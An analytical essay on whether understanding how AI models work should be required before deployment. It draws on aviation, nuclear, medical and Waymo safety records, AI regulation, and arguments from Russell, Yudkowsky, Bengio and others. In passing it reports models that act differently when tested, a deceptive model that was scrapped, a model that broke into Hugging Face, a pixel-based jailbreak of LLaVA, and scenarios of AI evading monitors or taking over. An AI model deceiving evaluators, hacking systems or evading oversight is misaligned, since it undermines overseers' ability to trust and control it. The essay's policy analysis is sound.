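| How can it fail? | Analysts rate the effects of each failure, though they may overlook interactions | Developers list the threats they can think of and learn of others from incidents |
| Who can check the answers? | Independent verifiers and a regulator that can refuse approval | Outside assessors whose access depends on the company |

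One of Anthropic's requirements illustrates the second and third rows. In its constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave, Anthropic asks Claude to act consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. An aircraft engineer with such a requirement would trace it to particular lines of code and check them. Anthropic can train the model towards the requirement and then test the result, but a model that behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested might well pass.

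The 737 MAX crashes showed that flight software can be flawed, but investigators could find out why MCAS had pushed the nose down by examining its design. After the July incident, Järviniemi and colleagues had to run experiments on Mythos 5 to look for an explanation, much as one would to explain an animal's behavior.

Most of the gaps in the table will take new science to close. The last one could be closed before anyone understands how the models work, if companies gave assessors their models' weights and governments gave a regulator the power to refuse a release.

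## The record of systems used without full understanding

People already rely on some AI systems that nobody fully understands, and a few of these have good records. Waymo's driverless taxis have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and an AI program has helped Swedish radiologists find more breast cancers. If a good record is enough to justify using a system, waiting for engineers to understand it first could lead to avoidable deaths.

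### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, which shares a parent company with Google, uses trained models to recognise objects and predict what other road users will do. According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares their crashes with the number it would expect from human drivers over the same distance. (The counts in the first two rows are approximate and follow from Waymo's percentages.)

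| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Any injury | 1,020 | 180 | −82% |
| Any injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Any injury, pedestrian hit | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Any injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |

The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on ordinary streets in the same areas, weighted toward the places where Waymo drives most. It includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo's cars drive more safely than the current mix of drivers in those cities, but they may not drive as well as a sober, attentive person. Nobody has good figures for how many miles sober people drive, so researchers can't easily work out their crash rate.

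Waymo also raises its figure for human drivers' injury crashes to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this correction, its cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

Waymo's own researchers developed the method in papers such as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (2023) and a later one by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*. The company publishes its mileage and a list of its crashes, and outsiders can check the list against the reports it must file with the government.

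### Independent checks

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, made its own comparison of self-driving cars and human drivers for 2021 to 2024. Because self-driving companies report far more minor bumps than people do, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. By this standard, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers. They ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often, but other vehicles ran into them only 40% less often.

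IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The overall results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin. The Austin result means little because the researchers had only about 555,000 Waymo miles there, according to Collision Repair Mag. At the average human rate across the four cities, drivers would have about two crashes over that distance.

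The evidence from insurance claims is similar. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which the insurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo. The study found 92% fewer injury claims than for drivers in general and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent cars, so the newness of Waymo's cars explains little of its advantage.

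None of these checks is completely independent. Waymo supplies the mileage, and the companies write the crash descriptions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to classify such descriptions and found that the classifications tended to follow the company's framing. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the self-driving car had hit the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven of them that way.

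Jang also found that about half of driverless crashes happened with no passenger in the car, so there were fewer people to hurt. In one comparison, someone was injured in 28% of self-driving crashes and 66% of crashes with human drivers. When Jang counted only self-driving cars with people in them, the self-driving figure rose to 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags inflate even when the car is empty, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbags inflate are also down by 82%. This makes it unlikely that empty cars explain most of the reduction.

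The mileage supports the claim that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes, including serious ones, than the average driver on the same city streets. It can't yet support a claim about deaths. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause only about three deaths in 271 million miles, so chance could easily account for a difference of one or two. The comparison also leaves out freeways, because Waymo has driven too few miles on them, and none of the cities gets much snow.

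### Faults that crash rates miss

In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. Its cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

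Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The software was in 3,067 cars. No car hit anyone as a result, so the fault would not have appeared in Waymo's crash figures. The fault, like the 737 MAX crashes, came from an interaction between parts of a system. The feature for making way had not caused this problem until engineers changed the predictions it relied on.

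Waymo found the cause in October and had updated every car by 17 November. A year later, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after the update.

The school bus fault also shows why the total mileage is weaker evidence about any one version of the software. In 2025, NHTSA estimated that Waymo drove about two million miles a week. The faulty software was in wide use for about seven weeks, or about 14 million miles. Human drivers would have about 53 injury crashes in that distance, enough for a useful comparison, but only about three with serious injuries. Even if Waymo changed nothing else during those weeks, that version's record alone could provide little evidence about serious injuries.

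Because the cars share software, they can also make the same mistake together. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the cars failing to recognise the construction zone, or giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo had already restricted freeway driving and made changes after six similar events in Phoenix in April.

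Shared software makes repairs faster too. In April, an empty Waymo car drove into floodwater. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that the car detected the water and slowed down but did not stop. Waymo did not yet have a permanent fix, but that same day it limited the danger by keeping its whole fleet away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely.

### The Swedish mammography trial

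Human-driven cars and Waymo's cars differ in many ways besides who is driving. A randomised trial avoids most such differences because chance decides who receives the new method. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report such a trial in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published in The Lancet.

Swedish clinics normally have two radiologists read each mammogram, an x-ray of the breast. In a trial of AI-supported screening, an AI program assigned each mammogram to one reader or two and helped the radiologists look for cancer. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 53,043 women in the group screened with AI and 52,872 in the group screened without it.

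Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women who did not have cancer, so the improvement did not come from raising more false alarms. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* summarises earlier results from the trial, in which AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

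The main question was how many women would learn between screenings that they had cancer, either because screening had missed it or because it had grown since. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The 12% difference, roughly 82 cancers against 93, was not statistically significant. The researchers had aimed to show that AI was not meaningfully worse than two radiologists, and they did.

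The trial's results are strong evidence for using the program in the same way, and getting them didn't require anyone to know how it recognised a tumour. But a radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial doesn't show that the program could work alone. The results might also differ with a new version of the program or at a clinic with different x-ray machines.

A trial could have exposed the asthma rule in the pneumonia model too, but probably only after some patients had died. Caruana's colleagues found the rule by reading the model, before it could harm anyone.

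### Medicines with unknown mechanisms

The philosopher Alex London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medical knowledge of causes is often incomplete, so showing that a treatment works can matter more than explaining it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone discovered how it worked. They still prescribe lithium to steady patients' moods, although scientists aren't sure why it helps.

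A plausible mechanism can mislead doctors about whether a drug will help patients. Patients who have extra, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed those beats, so doctors expected them to save lives. But in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 63 of 755 patients who took the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 who took a placebo.

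Maya Krishnan (2020) goes further in *Against Interpretability*, arguing that "interpretability" has no precise meaning and that people usually want it for some other purpose, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination. She thinks it is a mistake to treat interpretability as the goal, because it is only one way to achieve these purposes and there are often others. For example, an auditor could check whether a lending model treats women unfairly by comparing its decisions on similar applications from men and women.

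Krishnan's argument works well when people can measure what they care about. An auditor can check for unfair treatment of women because someone has thought to ask about it. Safety engineers also need to find dangers that nobody has thought of, and no list of outcomes to measure will include those. Rudin would add that a readable model is often as accurate as an opaque one, in which case engineers don't have to give up accuracy to understand the model.

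The comparison with medicines also has limits. An aspirin tablet contains the same substance today as it did in an old trial, so the trial remains relevant. A company can change a model every few weeks, and each change may invalidate some of the earlier evidence. Human bodies vary less than the situations a car or a chatbot may meet.

Doctors give a medicine to one patient at a time, and a bad reaction in one patient doesn't cause one in the next. Copies of a shared model can all fail at once in the same circumstances, as the seven cars did on the freeway. The difference is one of degree, because a medicine can also harm many people. Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors gave to pregnant women from the late 1950s, injured thousands of babies before manufacturers withdrew it. Nobody had properly tested it in pregnancy, so its apparently good record didn't cover that use.

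### Whether people meet the same standard

Society lets people drive even though nobody can trace a driver's decisions through the brain. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) suspect that critics hold machines to a higher standard because they overestimate how well people can explain themselves. The reasons people give for a decision often have little to do with how they reached it. Zerilli and colleagues think machines should offer the kind of explanations people accept from each other, which refer to aims and beliefs rather than brain processes.

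One of the school bus incidents gives this argument some support. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up children. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car asked a remote worker whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The incident suggests that human decisions need better explanations too, not only the machine's.

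However, the drivers of those five vehicles each made a separate decision, and correcting or punishing one would not affect the others. A fault in Waymo's software can affect thousands of cars. We also know a good deal about how people behave from living among them all our lives. A person who stops for a school bus on one street will probably recognise one on the next, but we have less reason to assume this about a trained model.

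A stricter standard is therefore reasonable when one system replaces thousands of separate human decisions. The charge that it is unfair is more persuasive when an AI program advises one doctor about one patient and the doctor can disagree.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself, with an Uber employee at the wheel to supervise it. Teoh and colleagues call the collision one of two crashes that damaged public confidence enough to shut down self-driving programmes.

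The NTSB's 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, reconstructs the final seconds from the car's logs:

| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Changed the classification several times between "other" and "vehicle" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle |
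| 1.5 | Classified her as "other" |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, but delayed any emergency response for one second |
| 0.2 | Began to slow the car and sounded an alert |

Investigators could explain much of this because engineers had written the rules involved. Whenever the software reclassified Herzberg, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she would go, so it repeatedly failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent needless braking. The designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The supervisor could have stopped the car, but she had been looking at her phone, and the NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

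The report does not explain why the software classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle, or why its classification kept changing. The logs recorded each classification but no reason that a person could follow. Uber could still prevent a similar crash by keeping the earlier positions and removing the delay, but its engineers would not know what else the software might misclassify.

Uber's earlier record contained little warning of the crash that killed Herzberg. In the 18 months before it, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car. Someone who saw only those figures might have concluded that other drivers were the main problem.

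### When a record is enough

A good record can justify using a system without knowing its mechanism if people use the system often, can see its failures, can limit the harm from each failure, and keep the system and its surroundings stable. The first two conditions make the record informative, the third makes it acceptable to learn from mistakes, and the fourth makes the past a guide to the future. Waymo and the Swedish program meet most of these conditions, whereas a trained reactor trip would not:

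| Condition | Waymo on city streets | AI in Swedish breast screening | Trained reactor trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent use | Enough to judge injuries, but not yet deaths | More than 100,000 women in the trial | A real emergency may never occur |
| Visible failures | Crashes are easy to see, but other dangerous driving may go unnoticed | Many missed cancers come to light before the next screening | A fault may stay hidden until an emergency |
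| Limited harm | Usually one crash at a time, unless many cars share a fault | A radiologist reads every mammogram | One failure could damage the reactor core |
| Stable system | Waymo changes the software and adds new places | Stable while clinics keep the same program and equipment | Stable if engineers freeze the weights |

When a system meets only some of the conditions, its operators can sometimes create the others. Waymo could introduce each new version in a few cars first, and look for illegal or dangerous driving as well as crashes. Cameras on Austin's school buses, which record passing vehicles, revealed one kind of failure before anyone was hurt.

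Reactor operators can't make real emergencies more frequent or let the protection system fail a few times to learn from the failures. A trip classifier that averages its sensors could have a perfect record for decades and then fail to shut the reactor down when the pressure rose while one sensor was stuck.

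## Whether understanding should be a condition of deployment

A regulator could prevent that failure by refusing to license the classifier until its builders can show how it decides. Some researchers want a similar condition for the most capable AI models. Others think it would be unnecessary, impossible to apply or too costly. None of the main AI laws in Europe, California or New York imposes it.

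### Russell's argument

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, argued to the US Senate twice in 2023 that understanding should be a condition of deployment. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), he recalls that AI researchers used to work much like aeronautical or nuclear engineers. They broke intelligence into parts, worked out the mathematics of each part and combined the parts, so they could usually predict whether a change would help. Deep learning replaced this method with training, and nobody knows the principles on which the trained systems operate. Russell told CNN that year that publishing the weights wouldn't solve the problem, because the companies don't understand them either.

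*Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) puts the burden of proof on developers, who should demonstrate rigorously to regulators that a system is safe before they release it, as the makers of reactors, aircraft and medicines must. Russell's answer for developers who can't do this is "so be it", according to *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), published by his research centre, CHAI.

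In the Paris talk that Bello hosted, Russell compared AI companies to someone planning to build a nuclear power station by piling up enriched uranium, with no idea how to stop it exploding. He also imagined an aviation industry that bred ever larger birds to carry passengers. The birds grew big enough before engineers had a working aeroplane, but they kept eating the passengers or dropping them in the ocean. The breeders had spent a fortune and wanted a licence anyway. Russell's point is that a company that chooses a technology it can't vouch for has created its own problem, and the regulator doesn't have to lower the standard to solve it.

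Russell thinks testing can't provide the assurance that safety-critical systems need. His example is LLaVA, a model that accepts pictures as well as text. By making 20 or 30 invisible changes to a million-pixel photograph of the Eiffel Tower, researchers got it to answer questions it had been trained to refuse. Random tests would almost never find those changes, but an attacker can search for them. Russell concludes that society needs mathematical guarantees, and that these can come only from understanding how a system operates.

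That last step is too strong. Verifiers have proved properties of small networks that nobody understands, although they can't yet do this for anything like a frontier model. Russell also asks for more than aviation does, since DO-178C requires neither a proof nor a failure probability. A rule requiring mathematical guarantees would exclude much of the software now used in aircraft. That software would satisfy a rule requiring good answers to the five questions, which would still exclude frontier models from dangerous roles.

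### Is AI a million times too dangerous?

Russell also makes a numerical argument in Whitworth's interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025). He uses a figure of 1 in 10 million a year for a reactor meltdown, suggests that people should accept a risk of human extinction of only 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion, and concludes that AI is 100,000 to a million times too dangerous.

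To check this, we need an estimate of the risk from AI with a time attached. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports one from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. If r is the yearly risk and it stays constant, then

1 − (1 − r)¹⁰ = 0.10

which gives r ≈ 0.0105, or about 1% a year. The result of the comparison depends on what we divide this by:

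| Yearly risk used for comparison | Source of the figure | The AI estimate is higher by a factor of about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | US regulator's limit for large core melts | 100 |
| 1 in 1 million | Russell's meltdown figure in another report | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | Russell's meltdown figure in Whitworth's interview | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | Russell's less strict limit for extinction | 1 million |
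| 1 in 1 billion | Russell's stricter limit for extinction | 10 million |

The limit in the top row comes from *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), and the figure of one in a million comes from Koch's *Germansplaining*. Russell's arithmetic works for the baselines he chose if all his figures are yearly, but his meltdown figure is a thousand times lower than the regulator's limit. It is also far lower than the industry's actual rate of about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, based on the five power reactors that melted down at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide.

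Correcting the baseline doesn't make the risk from AI acceptable, because human extinction would be far worse than a meltdown. With about 8.2 billion people alive, even a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 100 million amounts to 82 expected deaths a year. A 1% risk amounts to more than 80 million expected deaths. If anything, Russell's limits for extinction risk are more lenient than what regulators accept from reactors.

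The estimate of AI risk is less reliable than the estimate of meltdown risk. Engineers calculate the risk of a meltdown from the failure rates of pumps, valves and sensors, and other engineers can check the calculation, whereas Hubinger gave a personal judgement about something that has never happened. Even if he overestimated the risk by a factor of 1,000, it would still be about 1,000 times Russell's less strict limit, so a sceptic has to be extraordinarily confident to dismiss the argument. But no evidence available today could show that the risk is as low as 1 in 100 million. The comparison therefore shows that developers haven't met the burden of proof, but it is much weaker evidence of how large the risk is.

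It also matters which systems the estimate is about. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety saying that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. That would be a good reason not to build those aircraft, but passengers would learn little from it about the aircraft they were sitting in. Likewise, Hubinger's estimate gives us no information about a program that reads mammograms.

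Russell told NDTV that governments should set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence. Nuclear regulators have done this. *Taking control* (2023) cites a goal the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set in 1986, under which a plant may add no more than 0.1% to the cancer risk that people living nearby face from other causes. AI companies mostly define their thresholds in words rather than numbers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) gives the example of "meaningful uplift" to someone making a biological weapon, a threshold that identifies a real danger but is too vague to enforce consistently.

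### Systems that people grow

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reach a more drastic conclusion in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe modern AI systems as grown, not crafted, because nobody designs the weights. Training rewards behaviour, and many different internal goals could produce the same good behaviour during training. The trip classifier has this problem on a small scale, because a classifier that averages the sensor readings behaves the same as one that applies the two-out-of-four rule until a sensor sticks.

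Yudkowsky and Soares add that developers can't learn from their mistakes in the usual way, because they have to study an AI while it is too weak to overpower people and then rely on what they learned once it is strong enough. If they miss a difference between the two situations, they don't get a second attempt. DuPont's engineers, by contrast, could load more fuel into the B Reactor and start it again.

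Yudkowsky and Soares's argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a good one for not trusting an AI's behaviour during training. It is a weaker argument for the title's claim that everyone would die, because not knowing a system's goals should leave us uncertain whether disaster would follow. They answer that people would survive under very few of the goals an AI might have. Whether they are right depends on how closely training ties goals to behaviour, which researchers can't currently measure. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban on building superintelligence, so in their view a rule that required developers to understand a system before getting a licence would come too late unless it applied before training.

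### Building from parts with known meanings

In his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024), Russell proposes that the field build AI systems from elements that engineers understand, combined in ways they also understand, rather than treat AI as something that arrives from outside and then has to be made safe. One candidate is probabilistic programming, in which a program describes how the world produces the data and how likely each possibility is. The computer then works backwards from the data to the most probable causes.

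Suppose an engineer writes such a program for the reactor's four pressure sensors. It states that a working sensor reads close to the true pressure, and that each sensor has an independent 1% chance of being stuck at some arbitrary value. Three sensors now read 2,500 and one reads 1,500. If both pressures were equally likely beforehand, a single stuck sensor is a better explanation than three stuck ones by a factor of at least

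(0.01 × 0.99³) / (0.01³ × 0.99) = 0.99² / 0.01² ≈ 9,800

The real factor is larger, because three stuck sensors would rarely agree. The program would calculate a pressure of about 2,500 and trip the reactor, whereas the averaging network would not. A reviewer could also challenge each assumption, such as whether sensors that share a power supply fail independently.

But an engineer had to write that program. Russell, speaking in Paris about what might exist in 20 years, said that probabilistic programming lacks a way to learn a program's structure from scratch. Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* describes his current project, which combines probabilistic programming languages with formal verification and a theory of how to design agents from components. If such systems do learn their own structure, they may create thousands of variables that nobody has named. Every operation in a neural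 network has an exact meaning too, but people can't read the network without also knowing what its quantities stand for.

Russell's more modest proposal is a "formal oracle", an AI that only chooses the next valid step in a proof. Its conclusions must follow from the premises people give it, so it couldn't lie, and he thinks it would be fairly easy to prove safe. The proposal resembles the plan to have AI write verified programs and has the same weakness, which is that the premises may be wrong.

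Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, has a different design. He and his colleagues set it out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) under the name Scientist AI. It would have no goals of its own and would take no actions. One part would propose theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. People could then use it as a guardrail for an AI agent. Before the agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate

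P(harm) = Σ P(theory) × P(harm, if the theory is true)

If a system gives 90% weight to a theory under which an action has a 0.1% chance of causing harm, and 10% to a theory under which the chance is 20%, its overall estimate of the chance of harm is 0.0009 + 0.02, or about 2.1%. A guardrail with a limit of 1% would block the action. If the system used only the theory with the most weight, its estimate would be 0.1% and the guardrail would allow the action.

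Scientist AI wouldn't necessarily be easier to interpret than other models. Bengio and his colleagues expect to use large neural networks to do the estimating. Their case for safety therefore depends mainly on what they train the networks to compute, and someone would still have to check that the networks had learned it. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025, with about $30 million in funding, to develop the design. The 2025 paper is a research plan, and the strongest systems of late 2026 all come from companies that build agents.

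### Objections to the requirement

Nicholas Decker, an economics writer, thinks companies can manage the danger without first understanding their models. In *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026), he says the most likely catastrophe would come from an AI that evades the AI systems monitoring it for long enough to do great damage. He thinks companies can reduce that risk by spending more on monitoring and delaying whenever a situation looks dangerous. He sees no realistic path to extinction for at least three years.

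Recent events give this view some support. The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* reports that OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. Russell commented, "I think it's about time." Tests can therefore stop a release, but catching one model doesn't show how many others the same tests would miss, and that number matters more as models get better at recognising tests. In Paris, Russell pointed out that a test of a model that can plan is fully realistic only if the model can affect the real world, and then the test may cause the harm it was meant to rule out. Monitoring is worth having, but on present evidence nobody can say how much risk remains once it is in place.

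People would also die if a strict rule kept useful systems off the market. In 2020, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton asked people to imagine having cancer and choosing between a human surgeon with an 80% cure rate and an AI surgeon that can't explain how it works but has a 90% cure rate. He asked whether they would want the AI surgeon to be illegal.

Hinton's example assumes that we already know the cure rate. That makes it a good argument against banning every opaque model, but not for trusting one whose record can't reveal its worst failures. Hinton seems to draw this distinction too. In a 2023 remark that CHAI reproduces, he said companies shouldn't scale up the largest models further "until they have understood whether they can control it." A sensible requirement for understanding would depend on how bad a failure could be, as aviation's assurance levels do.

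A more technical objection is that a general-purpose model has no fixed use to certify it for. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that whether an output is harmful usually depends on the context. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether someone will attach a legitimate invoice or a virus. Russell largely concedes the point. He said in Paris that writing rules for what "safe" means in a general-purpose system is too difficult for now.

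Russell's reply is to prohibit a few plainly unacceptable behaviours, which he calls red lines. Developers would have to show in advance that their systems will not copy themselves without permission, break into other computers or advise terrorists on biological weapons. Some of these lines are easier to define than others. Security firms legally break into computers every day, but a rule could allow this when the owner has given permission. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 clearly crossed that line. It is much harder to say where a biology lesson becomes advice on weapons. The objection therefore rules out a general certificate of safety, but not a requirement for evidence about specific behaviours. Even for those, no frontier developer could supply the proof Russell wants.

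The most influential objection is probably about competition. US Vice President JD Vance warned at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Decker argues that if the leading companies paused, their rivals would catch up and take more risks. According to Fortune (2026), Russell believes that the heads of the main AI companies would each like to "disarm" but can't alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them.

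That is a reason for a rule that binds all the companies, as Russell wants. A condition on deployment also applies to anyone who sells in a market, wherever they built the product, just as a foreign aircraft needs approval before airlines can fly it in the United States. Russell told the World Economic Forum that people trust aeroplanes enough to board them because regulation is strict. The long grounding of the 737 MAX showed how much a manufacturer can lose when that trust fails. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) adds that, during an arms race with the Soviet Union, Chauncey Starr worked out the first methods for deciding how safe nuclear power should be.

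None of this fully answers the objection when the danger is extinction. A European rule about deployment wouldn't stop a laboratory elsewhere from building a dangerous system and using it privately. Russell's technical answer is computer chips that run only programs with a proof of safety attached. This would require almost every chipmaker to take part, and nobody can yet write such a proof for a frontier model.

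### When every part is understood

The sociologist Charles Perrow would have doubted that understanding is enough. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), prompted by Three Mile Island, he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody expects and where failures spread too fast for anyone to intervene. Adding safety devices can make matters worse, because each device adds new interactions. Perrow thought nuclear power had both features and that society should abandon it. His view is a challenge to anyone who treats the nuclear industry as the model for AI.

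Nancy Leveson, whose experiment with Knight showed that separately written programs fail together, makes a related argument in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She argues that safety is a property of the whole system, which can fail even when every part does what its designers specified. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that the legs unfolded as designed, but the jolt produced a brief signal like that of a touchdown. The software, which was designed to cut the engines on touchdown, then did so while the craft was still about 40 metres up.

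Perrow's and Leveson's examples show that understanding the parts isn't sufficient for safety, but Leveson's method suggests that it is necessary. The method treats a system as a set of controllers, each with a model of what it controls. For every command, analysts ask what would happen if the controller failed to give it, gave it when it was dangerous, gave it at the wrong time, or stopped it too soon or too late. They then look for ways the controller's model could be wrong. For the lander, they would ask what might make the software wrongly register a landing. If the software were a neural network, they couldn't look up the answer in its design.

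### What the law requires

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring understanding. Its strictest ordinary rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or act as safety components in the electricity supply, so a trained reactor trip would probably count. Article 13 requires such a system to be transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output and use it properly. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing it be able to understand its abilities and limits, avoid relying on it too much, override it and stop it. Developers must also document the system's general logic and main design choices.

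A developer could probably meet these duties by describing the network's layout, the training method, the test results and the known weaknesses. In Lillicrap and Kording's terms, this is knowledge of the recipe. The Act doesn't require anyone to know what the trained weights do. The technical standards that will spell out the details could require more, but they are late. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the EU postponed the rules, which aren't yet in force, partly so that companies would have the standards first. Cooley reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. Aircraft and cars mostly fall under their own safety laws, which is why EASA is writing separate rules.

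The duties on general-purpose models are already in force. Developers must document how they built and tested a model, and those with the most powerful models must also look for serious risks and reduce them. The delay didn't affect the European Commission's AI Office. It was due to take on its full enforcement role on 2 August 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendments expanded that role.

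California and New York have laws aimed at the largest developers:

| Law | Applies from | Main duties | Must anyone know the mechanism? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into products | Manage risks, document the system, make its output interpretable, provide human oversight | No |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Document the model. For the most powerful, also evaluate it, reduce serious risks and report incidents | No |
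| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | No |

New York came closest to setting a condition of deployment. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes before signing it that December, and the final law dropped the ban. Even the original bill would have required developers only to judge the risk, not to understand the model.

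Some proposals would require understanding. *Taking control* proposes that developers of the largest models show that the models are "safe, well-understood, and controllable" before going ahead. According to the summary service AInauten, Russell called in a June 2026 Guardian column for licences and minimum safety standards that would apply before anyone builds a frontier system. Under California's current law, a company can release a new model even if it says publicly that it doesn't know how the model works, provided it has published the required documents and followed its own framework.
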